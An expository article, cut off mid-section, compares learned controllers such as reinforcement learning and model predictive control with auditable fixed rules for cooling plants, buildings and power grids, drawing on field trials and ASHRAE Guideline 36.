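# When learned adaptive controllers should replace auditable fixed rules in infrastructure

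## Fixed rules, learned controllers and what makes a rule auditable

Control systems set how infrastructure equipment such as chillers, pumps, generators and signals operates from minute to minute. Engineers have mostly specified this in advance with fixed rules, which are control laws whose logic and settings change only when a person changes them. A learned controller instead uses a model or policy fitted to data. It can run a plant more efficiently, but it is harder to inspect before approval. Both kinds of controller can make ordinary decisions, such as how many chillers a building should run on a mild afternoon.

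### One chiller or two

A chiller cools water, which pumps then send round a building to cool its air. Suppose a plant has two chillers and one is running. ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes model rules for when to start the second in its Guideline 36. In the 2021 version (ASHRAE, 2021), the controller multiplies the water flow in gallons per minute by the gap in °F between the returning water and the target supply temperature, then divides by 24. This gives the cooling the building needs in tons (one ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed). The controller averages this figure over five minutes and divides it by the design capacity of the chillers already running. For screw chillers, a common type, the second chiller starts if this ratio stays above 80% for 15 minutes and is not already falling by more than 2.5% a minute.

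Suppose each chiller can deliver 200 tons, the water returns at 54°F, the target is 44°F, and the pumps move 360 gallons a minute. The building then needs 150 tons, which is 75% of one chiller's capacity, so the second stays off. If the flow rises to 408 gallons a minute, the building needs 170 tons, or 85%, and the second chiller starts 15 minutes later. It can stop once the load has stayed below 160 tons for 15 minutes. In case a broken flow meter makes the calculated load wrong, the second chiller also starts if the supply water stays 2°F above the target for 15 minutes.

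*Use of specialized controls packages can unlock cooling plant equipment efficiency*, in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes a plant with two 800-ton chillers and a simple rule that starts the second once the first has run above 85% load for ten minutes. The article acknowledges that operators can easily see whether such a plant is working as intended, but criticizes the rule for relying on capacity, because the most efficient switching point varies with the load and with the temperature of the water that carries heat away from the chillers.

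*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy for the same decision, which DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on two real sites. Every five minutes, the software took in 50 sensor readings and sampled about 100,000 candidate commands, each a set of twelve values covering temperature targets and on-off switches. For each candidate, a group of neural networks predicted how much energy the plant would use and whether 24 measured quantities would stay within their limits. The software discarded the candidates with a predicted violation and usually sent the plant the remaining candidate with the best energy score.

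That system has no written 160-ton threshold. Any switching point it has is implicit in the network weights and shifts with the other readings. Data from the trials show why this could save energy. Within one narrow band of outdoor conditions, two chillers drew more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less than one at 800. The policy used 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites than Trane's own written rules.

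### The feedback loop and the layers above it

Much of what either controller sends out consists of setpoints, target values such as 44°F for the chilled water. Holding a setpoint is the job of a feedback loop. The loop measures the output, subtracts it from the setpoint to get an error, adjusts a valve or motor accordingly, and measures again. Its usual form is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative, which Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, write as

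$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *e* is the error, *u* is the signal to the valve or motor, and the three gains *k* are numbers that an engineer sets. The proportional term responds to the present error, but by itself it leaves the output short of the target. In the textbook's test process, the shortfall is 50%, 33% and 17% at gains of 1, 2 and 5, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The integral term adds up past error and removes the shortfall. The derivative term extrapolates the error a short time ahead and damps the swings.

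A short proof that the integral term works shows what engineers can know about a fixed rule before switching it on. Suppose the loop settles, so *u* and *e* are constant. If *e* were not zero, its integral would keep growing and so would *u*, which contradicts the assumption that *u* had settled. The error must therefore be zero. The proof needs no model of the plant and does not assume that the plant is linear. It does assume that the loop settles, and badly chosen gains can prevent that.

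Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. The regulatory layer keeps the process at its setpoints, the supervisory layer above it chooses those setpoints, and a protective layer shuts equipment down or isolates it when a measurement passes a limit. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip, and they account for trips when they write supervisory rules. For example, in ASHRAE's sequence for some plants, the running chiller sheds a quarter of its load before the second one starts, because a sudden change of load could trip older machines.

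Most of the economic benefit comes from the supervisory layer. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) rates the impact of PID loops as mainly technical and says that significant economic benefits usually require another controller to optimize the loops' setpoints. Luo and colleagues also placed their policy in the supervisory layer. Trane's building management system remained below it, ran its own safety checks on each command, and could alter a command before it reached the equipment. Learning can also be used in the regulatory layer without replacing the existing controllers. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, recommends PID tuning as a test bed for reinforcement learning because the familiar loop stays in place and only its controller gains are learned.

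### From written thresholds to learning in service

Scheduled settings lie between the constant 80% threshold and the neural networks, closer to the threshold. A scheduled rule moves between prewritten values as conditions change. Guideline 36 uses a schedule for variable-speed centrifugal chillers, whose efficiency depends heavily on "lift", the temperature difference between the water leaving the condenser and the chilled-water setpoint. ASHRAE's formula for the switching threshold reduces to 0.9 × (*x* + 0.4), with a floor of 45% and a ceiling of 90%, where *x* is how far the lift has risen from its minimum (0) towards its maximum (1). At *x* = 0.3, the second chiller starts at 63% load. The schedule meets part of the trade magazine's complaint, and the rule is still fixed, since an engineer can plot the whole schedule on a sheet of paper. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry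 Engagement with Control Research* that airliners also fly on scheduled PID gains, at least partly because of the time certification takes.

In model predictive control (MPC), the engineer writes down a model of the plant, an objective and a set of limits, and an optimizer chooses the actions. The controller plans actions over a forecast horizon, carries out the first one, updates the measurements and forecasts, and plans again (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*). A reviewer can read the model and the limits, but has to run the optimizer to learn what it will do on a given afternoon. Refineries and paper mills have accepted this limitation for years. In a 2018 poll of 66 members of an industry committee on control, reported by Samad and colleagues, 62% credited MPC with high practical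 impact, compared with 91% for PID and 18% for adaptive control. About half of those polled had a background in process control, where MPC has most of its installations, but members from aerospace and the car industry rated it about as highly. Khabbazi and colleagues find that the heating and cooling industry has not widely adopted either MPC or reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can do without the hand-built model. It starts from a description of the task known as a Markov decision process, which has a few parts:

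- a set of states, here the sensor readings;
- a set of actions, here the setpoints and switches;
- a transition rule, which gives the chances of each next state and depends only on the present state and action;
- a reward for each step, which Luo and colleagues set to minus the energy used in five minutes.

A policy, written π, is any mapping from states to actions. ASHRAE's staging rule would count as one. The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect from there on:

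$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over unknowns such as the weather. Training searches for a policy with high value. Real plants fit this scheme loosely. Luo and colleagues admit that their sensor readings do not capture the complete state, and they replaced the discounted sum with average power over a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

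Developers can freeze a learned policy when training ends or let it keep learning. A frozen policy is a fixed function, even if it is hard to interpret, so earlier test results still describe the system in service. Luo and colleagues instead retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far, which suited a plant whose chillers foul and whose sensors drift. Daily retraining makes the system harder to approve, because the network that was tested is replaced the next day. Continued learning overlaps with adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own parameters while running, but an adaptive controller may be a simple formula with no neural network.

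### Four properties in one word

People call a control rule auditable when a reviewer can say in advance what it will do and afterwards why it did it. The term covers at least four properties: readable logic, predictable output, testable limits and traceable reasons for what the rule did. Rules have some of these properties without the others more often than the single word "auditable" implies.

Research on machine learning has had the same trouble with "interpretable". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on which notion of interpretability is meant. The most demanding notion is simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts a definition that requires a person to be able to take in the entire model at once and work out its output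 for a given input.

Guideline 36 has trouble meeting that standard. Its chiller-staging text runs to more than twenty pages, with an order of precedence among the thresholds and ten pairs of mutually exclusive procedures for different pipe layouts. The designer deletes whatever does not apply, so the installed sequence is shorter, and the guideline gives an engineering reason beside many of its numbers. Each clause is readable, but the whole is harder to follow. Practitioners have written in to check their reading of the pump-staging clauses, and ASHRAE replied with an official interpretation and a reminder that every project needs its own adjustment and tuning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, concludes more generally that a rule system with too many rules is not simulatable, while a network with a single artificial neuron is.

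*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a policy for a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The policy is in effect a network with no hidden layer and nine fitted numbers. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and takes the action with the largest sum. With the car at position −0.5 and rolling left at 0.03, the sums are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the car accelerates to the left. Anyone with a pocket calculator can predict every action, but nothing like ASHRAE's marginal notes explains why one of the nine numbers is 22.592 and not 15.

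The same researchers fitted some 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks and compared them on two stand-ins for human effort, the time to compute one action and the length of the policy written as plain code. Decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, took the least time because a single decision follows only one branch. Networks could be shorter than trees with a similar number of parameters. No human read any of these policies, so the result applies only to the stand-ins. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) takes the more common view that studies with human subjects have consistently favored trees. Much of the evidence usually cited for that view comes from classification models, including models of protein function, and may not apply to an operator watching a plant.

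Being able to read a rule's logic does not guarantee that people will foresee how it behaves. Guideline 36 contains a routine that adjusts the temperature setpoint of the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, in small steps and keeps going in whichever direction improves efficiency. In the first published version, if the load jumped and the towers could not get within 0.5°F of the setpoint, no clause applied and the setpoint could stick for hours. ASHRAE (2024) closed this gap with a clause that raises the setpoint by 1°F when the water is too warm and the tower fans are already at full speed. The guideline had always advised against the routine for plants with fast-changing loads. Still, the gap got through a consensus committee and into print, even though the logic was public and only a few lines long. The short text did make the repair easy to state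 and check.

The output of the large learned policy in the cooling trials is hard to predict because daily retraining changes the function and because the policy occasionally picks an action partly at random to gather more informative data. These practices have little to do with neural networks as such, and developers could switch both off.

The learned controller does better on the criterion of testable limits. Luo and colleagues imposed 59 limits on the commands themselves, and software can check these before sending a command, without understanding the networks that proposed it. The 24 limits on measured quantities are weaker because the software can only predict whether a command will keep them in range. Water temperature, for example, also depends on weather and load. The researchers therefore promise compliance only if the prediction is right. Trane's written rules gave no firmer assurance.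 They broke the same limits at a comparable rate, in some cases because people had set the limits too tight for either controller.

The remaining requirement is that an investigator can recover the reason for a decision after the event. The log for the written rule can record "load ratio above 80% for 15 minutes", which an investigator can check against the flow meter. This holds even for a rule set too long for anyone to hold in mind, because each decision uses only a few of its clauses. The log for the learned policy can record that two chillers scored better than one, along with the energy forecast behind each score. That gives a partial reason and is enough to show whether the forecast was wrong, but it is much harder to find out why the networks made that forecast.

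The choice for a given plant therefore depends on which layer the learned controller would take over, in which system, and on what evidence. It is seldom a choice between an auditable controller and an opaque one. A frozen policy that chooses water temperatures does not need readable logic if its commands have hard limits, PID loops and trips still work beneath it, and its savings hold up in a fair trial. A learned controller that replaced the trips would have nothing beneath it, so a reviewer would need to know its output in advance. Grids and traffic signals have their own versions of these layers, with different consequences when one fails.

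## Cooling of data centers and buildings

Cooling is a fairly low-risk place to try a learned controller. Water and concrete warm up slowly, so a poor command often takes minutes to do harm, and the old written rules can stay installed as a fallback. Google began using machine learning on its data center cooling about a decade ago, and other groups have since run trials in campus buildings, server rooms and houses. Reported savings range from a few percent to more than 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the rules the new controllers replaced and in how researchers measured the change.

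### From fifty readings to one command

The policy that Luo and colleagues tested searches candidate commands for the one with the best forecast, and has about one minute in every five to do so.

The team chose the policy's 50 sensor readings from 176 available. Each candidate command has twelve values, including a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, a flow for the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers to run. Even a coarse grid over all twelve would contain about ten million combinations, so the software fills in one value at a time and drops whatever breaks the written limits on commands. This leaves about 100,000 candidates. Most are close to the previous command and a few are further away, so the plant can make fine adjustments and occasionally a large one.

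Ten small neural networks then score every candidate. Each network produces 25 forecasts. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the limited quantities, such as the supply water temperature, will reach in that time. The ten networks share a design and a set of records, but they start from different random weights and see the records in a different order. They tend to agree where the records are dense and to scatter where the records are thin, so the software uses the scatter as a rough measure of its own ignorance. It takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten forecasts and keeps a candidate only if every upper limit *u* satisfies

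$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

with α set to 1. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. A candidate with a mean forecast of 44.6°F and a spread of 0.3°F passes, at 44.9. Another with the same mean and a spread of 0.6°F comes to 45.2, and the software rejects it.

Among the candidates that pass the forecast limits, the software normally sends the one with the lowest μ + ασ for power. A forecast of 300 kW with a spread of 5 (total 305) therefore beats a forecast of 296 kW with a spread of 12 (total 308). In about one decision in twenty, the software subtracts the spread instead, so the totals become 295 and 284 and the more uncertain candidate ranks first. It then draws a candidate at random, with better odds for the more promising ones. These exploratory commands fill gaps in the records, and they must still pass the forecast limits.

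The spread is an imperfect safeguard, because ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same error. The team therefore kept Trane's written rules as a fallback. Control returned to them automatically if no candidate remained or if the plant violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the policy off manually.

In the trials, the networks did not choose one of the twelve values, the number of chillers to run. A chiller could not start or stop more than once in two hours, and the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The team used engineering knowledge and the plant's past data to write separate rules for this decision, including when to go from one chiller to two. The learned part of the system controlled only temperatures, flows, pumps and towers.

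The system needed a lot of other manual work. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of their first lists contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted command. The plant produced only about 300 records a day. The team had roughly ten times as many records from Trane's rules as from the policy, but eventually trained on the policy's records alone, because the rules had held many settings constant and early models had learned to ignore the commands. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked.

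### Alternate days on two sites

The trials lasted three months at each of two sites, a chiller plant that served several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The policy and Trane's rules ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover, sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within matching conditions. The 9% and 13% savings are averages of these differences, with more weight given to conditions that occurred more often.

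Alternating controllers daily accounts well for weather but less well for stored heat. If one controller leaves a building slightly warm at the end of its day, the other has to remove that heat, and two hours may not be enough to clear the effect. The bias is probably small here because the policy ran only the chiller plant and did not choose room temperatures.

The season matters more, because the policy saved most when the weather was cool and the load was low, and both trials ran in the months between cool and hot weather. On hot days the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves the policy few choices, so the percentage saved should be smaller in a hot climate. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings in an ordinary building, because the project had tuned Trane's rules before the trial and most buildings have worse rules. The savings also grew as the trial went on. The researchers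 suggest more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible causes, but they had no time to run the side-by-side tests that would separate them.

The researchers traced part of the saving to the policy often setting the condenser water colder than Trane's rules did. The cooling towers then use more power, but the chillers use less, and the total falls. In the conditions the researchers compared, Trane's rules had kept the condenser setpoint constant. Guideline 36 has written rules that vary this setpoint with conditions, so an engineer could have captured some of this gain without a neural network. Other gains would be harder to get from written rules. For example, one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and the policy learned to set that chiller to 47°F so that the supply arrived at the permitted 45°F.

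### Google's move from advice to control

The core of this algorithm came from Google's own data centers, where cooling was easier to control. Demand for cooling in a data center is steadier than in a building that fills and empties every day, and the earlier system did not have to coordinate several chillers.

Google started in 2016 with neural networks that recommended settings for operators to review and apply. The company announced that year that this had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, a figure now mainly of historical interest. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the software could act by itself.

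By August 2018 it was doing so in several data centers. Every five minutes it took in readings from thousands of sensors, chose the settings with the lowest forecast energy use and sent them to the plant. Google surrounded it with eight safety mechanisms. Two of them screen a command before it takes effect:

- *Uncertainty estimation*: the software drops actions in which it has low confidence.
- *Two-layer verification*: the cloud software checks each action against limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system checks it again against its own.

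Two more watch the system while it runs:

- *Constant communication* between the cloud software and the plant.
- *Continuous monitoring* for broken limits.

The other four govern the way out:

- *Automatic failover* to a neutral state if the software breaks a limit.
- *Smooth transfer*, so that a failover does not jolt the equipment.
- *Written rules as backup* whenever the plant leaves AI control.
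- *Human override*, which takes precedence over any action of the software.

Only the uncertainty estimate depends on the networks. An engineer could review the other seven safeguards without examining the model, and they would work the same way if something else produced the commands. The safeguards did reduce energy savings somewhat, as Gamble and Gao acknowledge, because Google deliberately kept the software within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed.

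Savings in energy used per ton of cooling rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. The company attributes the increase to additional training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. One operator said that AI improves over time, while rules do not.

The evidence for that remark is weaker than that from the later building trials, because Google compared its plants with their own performance before AI control, not with rules running on alternate days. Any repair, new equipment or change in load since then could have changed the figure. The 30% and Luo and colleagues' 9 to 13% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that data centers are better suited to learned control. Rules also improve when someone rewrites them, which was the first step in the project with Trane.

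### Learning from records alone

Exploratory commands are hard to justify in a server room, where overheating can stop the business. Offline reinforcement learning avoids them by training only on records from existing controllers. Luo and colleagues had found such records nearly useless. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to develop a method that could learn from these records alone, and tested it in a large commercial data center in China.

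Their policy also works at a lower layer. Each server room has ten or eleven air-cooling units, in which a fan blows room air over a coil of cold water. PID loops normally adjust each unit separately. The learned policy replaces these loops and directly sets every fan speed and water valve in the room. It chooses up to 22 settings at a time, using about 80 readings taken every two to five minutes.

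Training rewards the policy for using little energy and staying cool. The reward is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

where *f* is the fan speed of unit *m*, *o* is its valve opening, *L* is the temperature of the air leaving it, and *T* is the temperature at sensor *n* in the cold aisle, the corridor from which the servers draw their air. The two ρ terms are temperature thresholds, and engineers choose the weights β. The fan speed enters as a cube because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan that runs 10% slower uses about 27% less power. The logarithmic terms act as a price on heat. Three degrees below the threshold such a term is about 0.05, at the threshold it is 0.7, and three degrees above it is about 3. This makes overheating expensive for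 the policy without forbidding it. Luo and colleagues had avoided penalties of this kind because they found it very hard to agree on the right prices.

The main danger in offline training is that a network may greatly overestimate the value of untried settings, because the old controllers tried only a narrow range. The policy then favors those settings, and no live trial corrects the error. Zhan and colleagues penalize the policy for straying from the recorded actions and for choosing actions that lead to physically inconsistent forecasts. To check consistency, they train one model to predict the next state from the present one and another to predict the change backwards, and require the two predictions to cancel. They call this time-reversal symmetry, though it requires only that the two models agree, not that heat can flow backwards. The networks also have a built-in map of the room that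 links each sensor to its neighbors and to the nearby cooling units.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms during 2024. The operator first let it control four units, then six and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% compared with the PID loops, with no breach of the temperature limits. They also compared the policy with MPC and other learned methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Two of the other learned methods used less energy but let the cold aisle overheat.

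The 14 to 21% reduction is in the energy used by the air units as a share of the energy used by the servers. In one room, that share fell from about 6% to about 5%. The researchers say that all cooling takes 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical large data center, so this measure probably leaves out most of the cooling energy. The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly further, which shifts some of the work to the chillers. The researchers expect the extra chiller load to be marginal, but the measure does not include it.

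The timing of the comparisons also limits the result. The baseline figures come from two periods of about seven hours in early May. Tests later that week, with the policy controlling four or six units, showed savings of 14 to 18%. The 20 and 21% savings come from runs in October and November, when the policy controlled every unit, but they were measured against the same May baseline. A summer test gave a better comparison, with the policy and the PID loops each controlling four units for 14 consecutive days. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, and the cold aisle stayed below 25°C under both.

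The 2,000 hours without a safety breach are encouraging, but too few to show that breaches are rare. If breaches occur at a steady rate, this record rules out only rates above about one per 670 hours at 95% confidence, so a room that runs all year could still have a dozen.

Neither team tested liquid-cooled servers, so it is also unclear how much of the saving would carry over to newer server rooms that pipe coolant to the chips. Room fans do much less of the cooling there, so a policy that saves energy by slowing fans has less to save. But pumps, chillers or cooling towers must still remove the heat from the building, and the trade-offs that Luo and colleagues' policy exploited would remain in some form.

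### How much of the saving needs learning

Khabbazi and colleagues tried to establish how much advanced control saves across the field by collecting 104 papers that describe 206 tests of MPC or reinforcement learning in real buildings. They found that 71% of the papers used methods that could produce misleading results. Three of these methods in particular each tended to accompany higher reported savings.

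Some teams measured the new controller's energy use in the real building but estimated the old one's with a computer model. Such models can easily be wrong by 10 or 20%, which is as large as the saving being measured, and researchers tune them by hand. Other teams controlled only a few rooms. If the controller lets one of these rooms cool down in winter, the room draws heat from its neighbors, and the test doesn't count the extra energy needed to heat them. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27% in tests of part of a building and 13% in tests of a whole one, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.004).

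The remaining problem was that short tests can overstate savings. A new controller may start with warm walls, use their stored heat for a few days, and leave them cold for the next controller. In houses, reported cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer tests.

The reviewers then kept only the 53 tests that had a measured baseline, covered all or a large part of a building, and ran for at least seven days. Weighted by test length, the average saving on energy bills was 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. The commercial average pools MPC with reinforcement learning, but the home average comes entirely from MPC because no home test of reinforcement learning in the review lasted seven days. Energy savings in the remaining tests ranged from −0.4% to 60%. Only 9% of all the papers gave a confidence interval.

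These filters cover how a team measured the old controller but not whether that controller was any good. This is a serious gap because many buildings run on poor rules. *Energy Saving Estimation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Supervisory Setpoint Reset Controls* (2025), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, attributes these poor rules to designers and contractors assembling control sequences ad hoc from scattered information. Even a trial that measures such a building perfectly can credit a learned controller with savings that better fixed rules would have delivered.

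Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the missing comparison. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) describes three field tests in the laboratory's test building, which a rooftop unit heats and cools by sending air to adjustable boxes in each zone. One test used conventional control, one used rules from Guideline 36, and one used reinforcement learning. The Guideline 36 rules included "trim and respond", a routine that keeps easing a setpoint towards lower energy use and moves it back when enough zones call for more heating or cooling. The researchers then estimated a full year's energy use with a model that they had calibrated to the building. With conventional control set to 100, energy use came out as follows:

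| | Conventional control | Guideline 36 rules | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field tests | 100 | 55 | 34 |
| Annual simulation | 100 | 58 | 46 |

Reinforcement learning cut annual energy use by 54%, but published rules that anyone can read could have delivered 42 of those 54 percentage points. Learning added the other 12, lowering energy use from 58% to 46% of the baseline, or about 21% below the rules. In a building that spends $100,000 a year on heating and cooling, the better rules would save $42,000 and learning another $12,000. That additional $12,000 is the benefit to weigh against the cost and risk of a controller that is harder to inspect.

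Learning had a larger advantage in the field tests, with energy use 38% below the Guideline 36 rules. The simulated annual figures are a safer guide to a year's energy bill because the simulation can run all the controllers through the same seasons. These figures depend on a model, but all three controllers share it, so the comparison avoids the mix of measured and simulated results that Khabbazi and colleagues warn about. The results come from one test building with one kind of equipment, and the gain may be divided differently in other buildings.

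Learning still saves a substantial further 21%, and Luo and colleagues' learned controller also beat rules that had already been tuned. Good rules also take work to install, and many owners never install them. If an owner would otherwise run the old sequence for another ten years, installing a learned controller gains all 54 points.

Improving the rules first still has a practical benefit, because the plant reverts to them whenever a learned controller fails or someone switches it off. If the Oak Ridge policy ran for 90% of the year, energy use would average about 51 with the conventional rules as the fallback and about 47 with Guideline 36. The building would also be better off under Guideline 36 on days when something had gone wrong.

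*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues) describes Amazon's work on economizers, the parts of a rooftop unit that let in outdoor air when it is cool enough to replace mechanical cooling. Written rules for economizers have long existed, so a buyer of a learned controller should ask how much it saves compared with a good set of those rules.

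### A learned and a hand-built controller in one house

Optimization can also save energy without a learned policy. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches in the same occupied house, a 1920s building in Indiana with a heat pump and an electric backup heater. The study compared 23 usable days of winter data from each controller with 65 days under the house's ordinary thermostat.

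The two controllers were closer relatives than their names suggest. Both planned 24 hours ahead with a simple physical model, in which the house stores heat and exchanges it with its own walls and with the outdoors. The version for reinforcement learning was

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(Q + A\,I + \frac{W - T}{R_1} + \frac{O - T}{R_2}\right)$$

Here *T* is the indoor temperature, *C* is the heat the house stores per degree, *W* is the temperature of its walls and other heavy parts, *O* is the outdoor temperature, and the two *R* terms measure how well the house resists heat flow. *Q* is the heat from the equipment, *I* is the strength of the sunlight, and *A* is how much of that sunlight becomes heat indoors. For MPC, engineers fitted the model in stages and forecast the sun's contribution separately. The learning controller fitted six physical numbers and three weights in its objective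 function by itself. It first learned them by imitating the old thermostat's records, then adjusted them in service.

This made setup quicker. The researchers estimate that setting up the algorithm for a new house would take about two days for reinforcement learning and five for MPC. But the automatic fit was less accurate. During the trial *A* became negative, so the model treated sunshine as a source of cooling. The researchers could spot the error because *A* had a physical meaning, and it would have been much harder to find if it had been spread over thousands of network weights.

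At equal outdoor temperatures, reinforcement learning used 22% less energy than the thermostat and MPC used 20% less. Part of the saving came from a cooler house, because the thermostat had held it at 21°C day and night, while both new controllers aimed for 20°C by day and 18°C at night. On days with the same gap between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 7.3% for reinforcement learning and 12.7% for MPC. The 95% interval for reinforcement learning ran from about −1% to 15%, so the trial does not rule out that it saved nothing once the house was equally warm.

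MPC also did better on comfort and reliability. A standard formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under reinforcement learning, compared with 9% under MPC and 8% under the old thermostat. The figure for reinforcement learning fell to 10% when calculated from the thermostat's own sensor, which switched the heat pump. Failures of outside software and sensors interrupted reinforcement learning five times, for a total of about a week. The two controllers ran two winters apart, and a different team or algorithm might have reversed their order, so Mulayim and colleagues present the trial as a case study. They also cite an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved just over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%.

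Correcting for indoor temperature removed about two-thirds of the learned controller's apparent saving. The trial did not include the fairer baseline, an ordinary programmable thermostat, which can follow a schedule of 20°C by day and 18°C at night.

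## Power grids

A power grid gives a controller less room for error than a cooling plant. Wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Mistakes also spread, because when one line drops out, its power shifts immediately to neighboring lines. Grid operators use fixed rules for the fastest jobs and optimization under human supervision for the slower ones. Researchers have tried learned controllers on many of these jobs, almost always in simulation.

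### From milliseconds to hours

| Job | Typical time scale | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (isolating a faulty line or machine) | Milliseconds | Fixed rules |
| Voltage and frequency control at each generator | Seconds | Fixed feedback loops |
| Regional voltage and frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Feedback loops, with some optimization |
| Dispatch (choosing each generator's output) | About every five minutes | Optimization |
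| Network-wide voltage targets | 15 minutes to hours | Optimization |
| Rerouting power by switching | Minutes or longer | Human operators, with simulation |

A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker when the current exceeds a setting. The relay acts too quickly for a person to approve the decision, so engineers calculate the settings in advance. Settings that suit one state of the grid can be wrong in another, and such mismatches have helped spread some blackouts.

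Generators jointly stabilize grid frequency through a proportional rule called droop. With a typical droop of 5%, a fall in frequency from 50 to 49.95 Hz (0.1%) makes a generator raise its output by 2% of its capacity. Like any proportional controller, droop leaves some error, so a slower central loop, automatic generation control, adjusts selected generators until the frequency is back at its target.

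*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes how voltage control is also layered, with three layers used in France, Italy and China. A regulator at each generator responds within several seconds. A regional controller takes several minutes to correct the voltage at a few representative points, and an optimizer resets the targets for those points every 15 minutes to several hours. According to the paper, operators still adjust most controller settings by hand because real-time optimization needs an accurate model of the whole system.

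Learning has a clearer purpose where no accurate network model exists. *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a learned voltage controller for local distribution networks, whose models are often incomplete or wrong. PSERC, a US university research consortium, addressed faster events by training a policy in simulation to change generators' voltage references after a large disturbance, before a local voltage failure could cascade.

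### Optimal power flow and the price of a small error

Dispatch is a version of a problem called optimal power flow. The operator looks for the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand and keeps the network within its limits:

$$\min_{P,\,V,\,\theta}\ \sum_k c_k(P_k)$$

subject to

$$P_i^{\text{gen}} - P_i^{\text{load}} = \sum_j P_{ij}(V,\theta) \quad \text{at every bus } i$$

$$P_k^{\min} \le P_k \le P_k^{\max}, \qquad V_i^{\min} \le V_i \le V_i^{\max}, \qquad |S_{ij}| \le S_{ij}^{\max}$$

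A bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet. *P* is power, *c* is the cost of generating it, *V* is the size of the voltage at a bus, and *θ* is that voltage's phase angle, or how far its wave runs ahead of those at other buses. *S* is the total flow on a line, including reactive power, which swings back and forth without delivering energy but strongly affects voltage. Reactive power has its own balance equation.

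The difficulty lies in the flow between two buses,

$$P_{ij} = g_{ij}V_i^2 - V_iV_j\left[g_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + b_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right]$$

where *g* and *b* describe the line electrically. The products, sines and cosines make the full problem slow to solve and can trap a solver in an answer that is only locally best. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, note that nearly all commercial tools use a simpler version to get fast answers. It fixes every voltage at its nominal value and treats the angles as small, which leaves a flow proportional to the difference in angle. That works well for dispatch but contains no information about voltage.

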